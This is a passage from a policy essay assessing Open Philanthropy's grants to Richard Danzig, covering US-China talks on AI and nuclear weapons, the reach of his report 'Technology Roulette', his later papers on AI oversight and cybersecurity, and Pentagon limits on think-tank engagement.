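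The statement required little of either government. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country was about to give AI control of its weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings and analysis behind that decision. Two months earlier, a summit in Seoul had produced a broader, non-binding promise of human control over "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

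China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Xi met President Donald Trump in October 2025, but no further talks had followed by early May 2026, according to CNAS (2026). CNAS urged Trump to reaffirm human control at his next meeting with Xi and to move discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts.

That meeting took place in Beijing later in May. China had refused beforehand to discuss its growing nuclear arsenal. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two leaders could still compare their fears about AI and nuclear escalation. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reported that Trump said afterward they had discussed denuclearization, but that China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement.

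The summit led to plans for a US–China dialogue on reducing AI risks. In July 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argued for an exchange of technical best practices and against anything like an arms control deal. The exchange would cover cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, but not export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted each side to send technical experts along with senior officials, after a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled. Their plan drops Danzig's treaties and shared controls but keeps the talks about mistakes, which two distrustful governments could probably begin soonest.

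## How the ideas reached officials, and what can be traced to the grants

Danzig's advice works only if program managers, commanders and diplomats carry it out. Open Philanthropy paid for him to reach such people through the report, a workshop, about four speeches and, from late 2018, outreach abroad.

In the ChinaTalk interview of July 2025, Danzig said that military leaders are unlikely to change the Pentagon alone, because they work by consensus and compete for resources. In his account, civilian leaders who want change have to work with open-minded officers. Civilian leaders can move money between services, and they recommend officers for three- and four-star rank, which shows everyone below what to study. Congress, he said, matters "more as a brake or an accelerator than as a steering wheel". If he is right, a talk to officers and analysts does little unless some of the listeners control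 budgets and promotions, or one day will.

### The launch and the rest of the outreach

CNAS launched *Technology Roulette* at its Washington office on June 4, 2018, with Scharre as host. Danzig appeared with James Cartwright, a retired Marine general who had been Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the American military; Jeff Alstott, a program manager at IARPA; and Valerie Browning, who directed DARPA's Defense Sciences Office.

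The speakers suited Danzig's advice about design. Alstott and Browning worked at agencies that decide which technologies to start, and Danzig wants people to ask at that stage how a system could fail. But Alstott's agency already used the questions that Danzig reprinted, so Danzig probably didn't need to persuade Alstott. The panel was less suited to the advice about planning and diplomacy. Its only speaker from high command had retired, and none of the speakers came from the offices that buy weapons, from Congress or from a foreign government, though officials from those places may have been in the audience. The panel shows that Danzig could get senior people to discuss his report, but not that they agreed with it or did anything differently afterward.

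A general web search finds no record of the workshop or the four speeches. This is only weak evidence that they did not happen, since intelligence agencies seldom publicize their visitors. The foreign outreach is even harder to trace, because Open Philanthropy described it only as something Danzig intended to do. Testimony to Congress would be easier to trace, since committees usually publish it, but neither grant description mentions any.

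### Who took up the ideas

The best-documented results are the report and its launch. They show that Danzig delivered the main thing the 2017 grant was for, but they provide no information about his readers.

The main press coverage was the article in Breaking Defense, a trade publication for people who work in or sell to the armed forces. The article is datelined CNAS, so the launch probably prompted it. Its author printed all six groups of IARPA's questions and made the headline about the weakness of relying on a human in the loop. The headline was a good choice for Pentagon readers, whose leaders were promising this safeguard. Officials could have learned much of the report's advice from the article without opening the report, but it is unknown whether any did.

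Arms control scholars were citing *Technology Roulette* by about 2019, and *The Manhattan Trap* borrowed its title in 2025. The phrase has lasted, at least among people who already worried about an AI race. But Open Philanthropy was paying to reach other readers, and these citations are little evidence of how weapons program offices work. In the 2025 interview, Danzig named *Driving in the Dark*, his earlier paper on the limits of prediction, as one that people still assign.

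An official document that adopted the ideas and credited them to Danzig would be much stronger evidence, but none has surfaced. Similar language is not enough, because some of it, as in the Pentagon's 2012 directive, is older than the report. It would be more convincing if an agency began asking questions like IARPA's after June 2018 and cited the report as its source. A military exercise about an accidental American attack would also be some evidence if its planners credited the report.

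According to Breaking Defense, Matheny was already using the checklist at IARPA when the report came out, so the report got the idea from the agency, and IARPA's use of it isn't an example of the report's influence. Danzig consulted for IARPA and may have helped shape the questions, but if so, he did that through his consulting rather than the grants.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Even if a Pentagon policy cited the report directly, it would be unclear how much credit the grants deserved. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2018 that the first grant had "allowed Dr. Danzig to produce" the report, but he had drafted the manuscript before the award. The grant may have helped him finish the report sooner or improve it, but it can hardly account for the argument.

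Danzig also had ways to meet important people outside his advisory work. In autumn 2018, RAND (2018), a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, listed him as a trustee. The other trustees included Chuck Hagel, a former Secretary of Defense, and Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden. The renewal was meant to help him reach American officials and foreign leaders, and he already sat on a board with former members of both groups.

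Other people were giving similar warnings. Scharre had published on accidents with autonomous weapons at the same think tank in 2016. An official who became more careful in 2019 might have been influenced by Scharre, by Danzig, or only by a bad experience with software.

The grants may still have done some good. If someone heard Danzig speak and then asked one more question about a dangerous program, there would be no public record of it, whereas a change in how a whole agency vets its projects would probably become public eventually. The lack of a known example after eight years is therefore some evidence against a large effect, but almost none against a small one. Interviews with officials who heard him would be more informative than any search for documents.

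### Machines as junior bureaucrats

Danzig went back to the problem of control in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), a paper for CSET. Open Philanthropy was CSET's main founding donor, but it is not clear who paid for this paper.

Danzig calls markets, bureaucracies and machines "artificial intelligences" because people invented them to handle more information than one mind can. Each reduces the world to narrow inputs and looks for patterns in them. A market turns a harvest into a price, a bureaucracy turns an applicant into entries on a form, and a computer turns a photograph into bits. None of them understands the circumstances behind its inputs, so they can be rigid and hard to explain. Danzig lists "risks of loss of control" among the problems all three share.

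Danzig uses the comparison to propose that agencies treat AI systems the way they treat low-level officials. He thinks the usual engineering practice of testing a machine, accepting it and putting it to work is not enough for a machine that keeps changing. An agency trains and certifies a new clerk, but it also keeps the clerk on probation, audits the work, and then widens the job or takes it away. Similarly, it might first give an image-sorting AI system satellite images that analysts had already checked. It would add new images only after the system had built a good record, and would stop using it for the job if its errors increased. The proposal fills a gap left by *Technology Roulette*, in which Danzig had pressed for more care at the design stage.

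He is also less worried about opacity than he was in 2018, when he listed it as a cause of accidents. People accept stock markets that nobody can predict, and he points out that a predictable market would be useless. He distinguishes between a system's subjects, users, partners and overseers, and argues that opacity can be harmless in the system's relationship with one group and unacceptable in its relationship with another.

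The analogy with clerks is helpful but limited, because a clerk handles one case at a time and wants to keep the job, while a thousand copies of one AI model share the same fault and could all act on it before an auditor had looked at the first case. Danzig concedes part of this when he says that societies took centuries to develop controls on markets and bureaucracies, and that they will have much less time to do so for machines. He expects regulation to come only after failures, as it did with the other two.

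### The 2025 paper on cybersecurity

In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, which RAND published in 2025, Danzig warns officials that they urgently need to prepare for AI's effects on software security. He worked on the paper for six months and joked to ChinaTalk's interviewers about how few people had read it. It is uncertain who funded the paper. RAND notes that donors support much of the research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology, the successor to the center that produced the paper, but that does not identify who paid for Danzig's work.

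Danzig starts from the premise that AI automates both repairing software and attacking it. Whoever gets a new capability first has an advantage that is "significant but perishable". Suppose a new model can find hundreds of unknown flaws in programs that both the United States and China use. The country that has the model first can repair its own systems before the other can attack them. It can also hide exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in its rival's systems and hold them in reserve as a deterrent. But a few months later the rival has an equally good model. Danzig cites the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi as examples of how fast others catch up.

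He thinks the Pentagon is badly placed to use those months. It has too few senior people who understand AI, and it is too distant from the companies that build it. It also has no separate cyber service alongside the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, so nobody argues for cybersecurity with the same weight when leaders divide the budget.

Danzig has little patience with officials who would rather wait for artificial general intelligence to solve everything. He compares them to members of the Joint Staff in the 1990s who did not want to vaccinate troops against anthrax because a vaccine against all biological threats might be developed. He got the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg to tell those Joint Staff members that such a vaccine was a fantasy.

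### Whether Danzig changed his mind

In 2018 Danzig told officials that superior technology would not make them secure. In 2025 he told them to acquire it quickly, which seems to be a change of view.

The hidden exploits are the hardest part to reconcile with the earlier report. Breaking Defense explained in 2018 that a cyberweapon has to fit specific flaws in its target, so if the enemy starts repairing them, the owner must use the weapon before it stops working. Danzig saw a similar pressure to move first in the mobilization plans of 1914, and an advantage that could soon be lost would create it again. A rival that discovered the exploits could also reasonably conclude that an attack was coming, which is the kind of misreading IARPA's questions were meant to prevent.

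Rapid adoption also puts into service more of the novel, opaque and interacting systems that Danzig had blamed for accidents. An AI system that rewrites a warship's software overnight might fix a hundred flaws and introduce one that nobody notices. Danzig's complaints had also changed. He told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had emphasized AI safety and was right to be concerned about the technology's consequences, but had not tied AI closely enough to national security.

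The two positions can be read as consistent because Danzig never opposed superiority in the 2018 report and already expected rivals to catch up quickly, which is what "perishable" implies. If a country's lead will not last, it should prepare for others to catch up and make good use of the time before they do. Repairing its own software does both. It also makes sabotage, which Danzig had counted as a form of loss of control, harder.

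He also still feared that the victim of a malfunction would mistake it for an attack, and that competition "may cause all kinds of bad acts because people are paranoid". He then withdrew the word "paranoid", since such people might be right. He thought it was probably good for humanity in the long term that America had competitors, because they restrain American power, though he did not want them to prevail.

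Danzig's premises seem to have changed very little, though his emphasis has changed a great deal. His recommendations conflict over planting exploits, but there is no real conflict over repairing software. If the United States did plant exploits, it would need the hotlines and joint planning he proposed in 2018 more than ever. In other areas, the 2022 paper suggests reconciling speed with caution by adopting a system early but keeping its duties narrow until its performance justifies wider ones.

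The change of emphasis matters because the grants were meant to make officials more careful. Danzig had thought about dangerous technology for longer than almost anyone in his audience, and he came to want both more care and more speed. A busy general could easily take in only his argument for speed.

### The Pentagon's retreat from think tanks

Open Philanthropy paid for Danzig to reach the Pentagon through a Washington think tank, which has since become harder to do. In July 2025 the Pentagon pulled its officials out of the Aspen Security Forum, a prominent conference, and then moved to restrict their participation in think-tank events generally. Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025) described a suspension of all participation. Bertuca (2025), in *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events*, reported only a review, in which the Pentagon's press office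 would vet every event that invited defense officials. The test was whether an organization or event ran "counter to the values of this administration". Even Pentagon staff were apparently confused about the rules.

The decision that named CNAS came on February 27, 2026. Hegseth's memo, *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (Department of War, the Pentagon's new name for itself, 2026), canceled 93 fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions, starting with the 2026–27 academic year. Two of the 93 were at CNAS. Harvard lost 21, and seven Washington think tanks and nonprofits lost 15 between them. *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman, Sean Parnell* (2026) confirms the memo and mentions universities but not CNAS. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) printed the full list, which includes CNAS. The memo does not stop officials from meeting CNAS's staff or reading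 its reports.

These fellowships often go to rising mid-career officers, according to FOX 21's *Pentagon's break with Ivy League leaves colleges bracing for further changes*. Two places a year would bring only about 20 officers through CNAS in a decade. But a year at a think tank exposes them to an idea for much longer than a speech would, and some could later hold the posts that Danzig considers decisive. Experts who spoke to NOTUS expected the cuts to separate the military from institutions that study AI and other technologies it says it cares about. *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools* (Ma, 2026) gives the example of Carnegie Mellon University, which lost its fellowships although the Army's AI center is there.

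The memo's criteria for replacement institutions, which include "minimal relationships with adversaries" and "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department", may matter more than the two lost places. The 21 candidates are universities, colleges and government centers, and none is an independent think tank. A think tank that wanted to qualify would have good reason to avoid publishing a report like *Technology Roulette*, which publicly questions a central military aim and recommends planning with opponents. It might also avoid projects like the working group with Russian and Chinese experts that Open Philanthropy paid CNAS to set up. But Hegseth gave no specific reason for dropping CNAS, so such work may not have been the cause.

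The vetting of events is more relevant to outreach like Danzig's. If it still applies, Browning would need the Pentagon's approval to take part in a launch like the one in June 2018, because DARPA is part of the Pentagon. Cartwright would not need approval, because he had retired, and neither would Alstott, because IARPA belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. CNAS could still hold the event, but fewer of the people Danzig most wanted to persuade might be there.

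Danzig's credentials may also count for less at the Pentagon than they once did. According to Axios, Washington's national security community values high-level experience "above almost all else", but Trump's "America First" supporters see a long résumé as a long record of doing things wrong. Congress or allied governments would probably be more receptive to Danzig, who was Navy Secretary in the Clinton administration.
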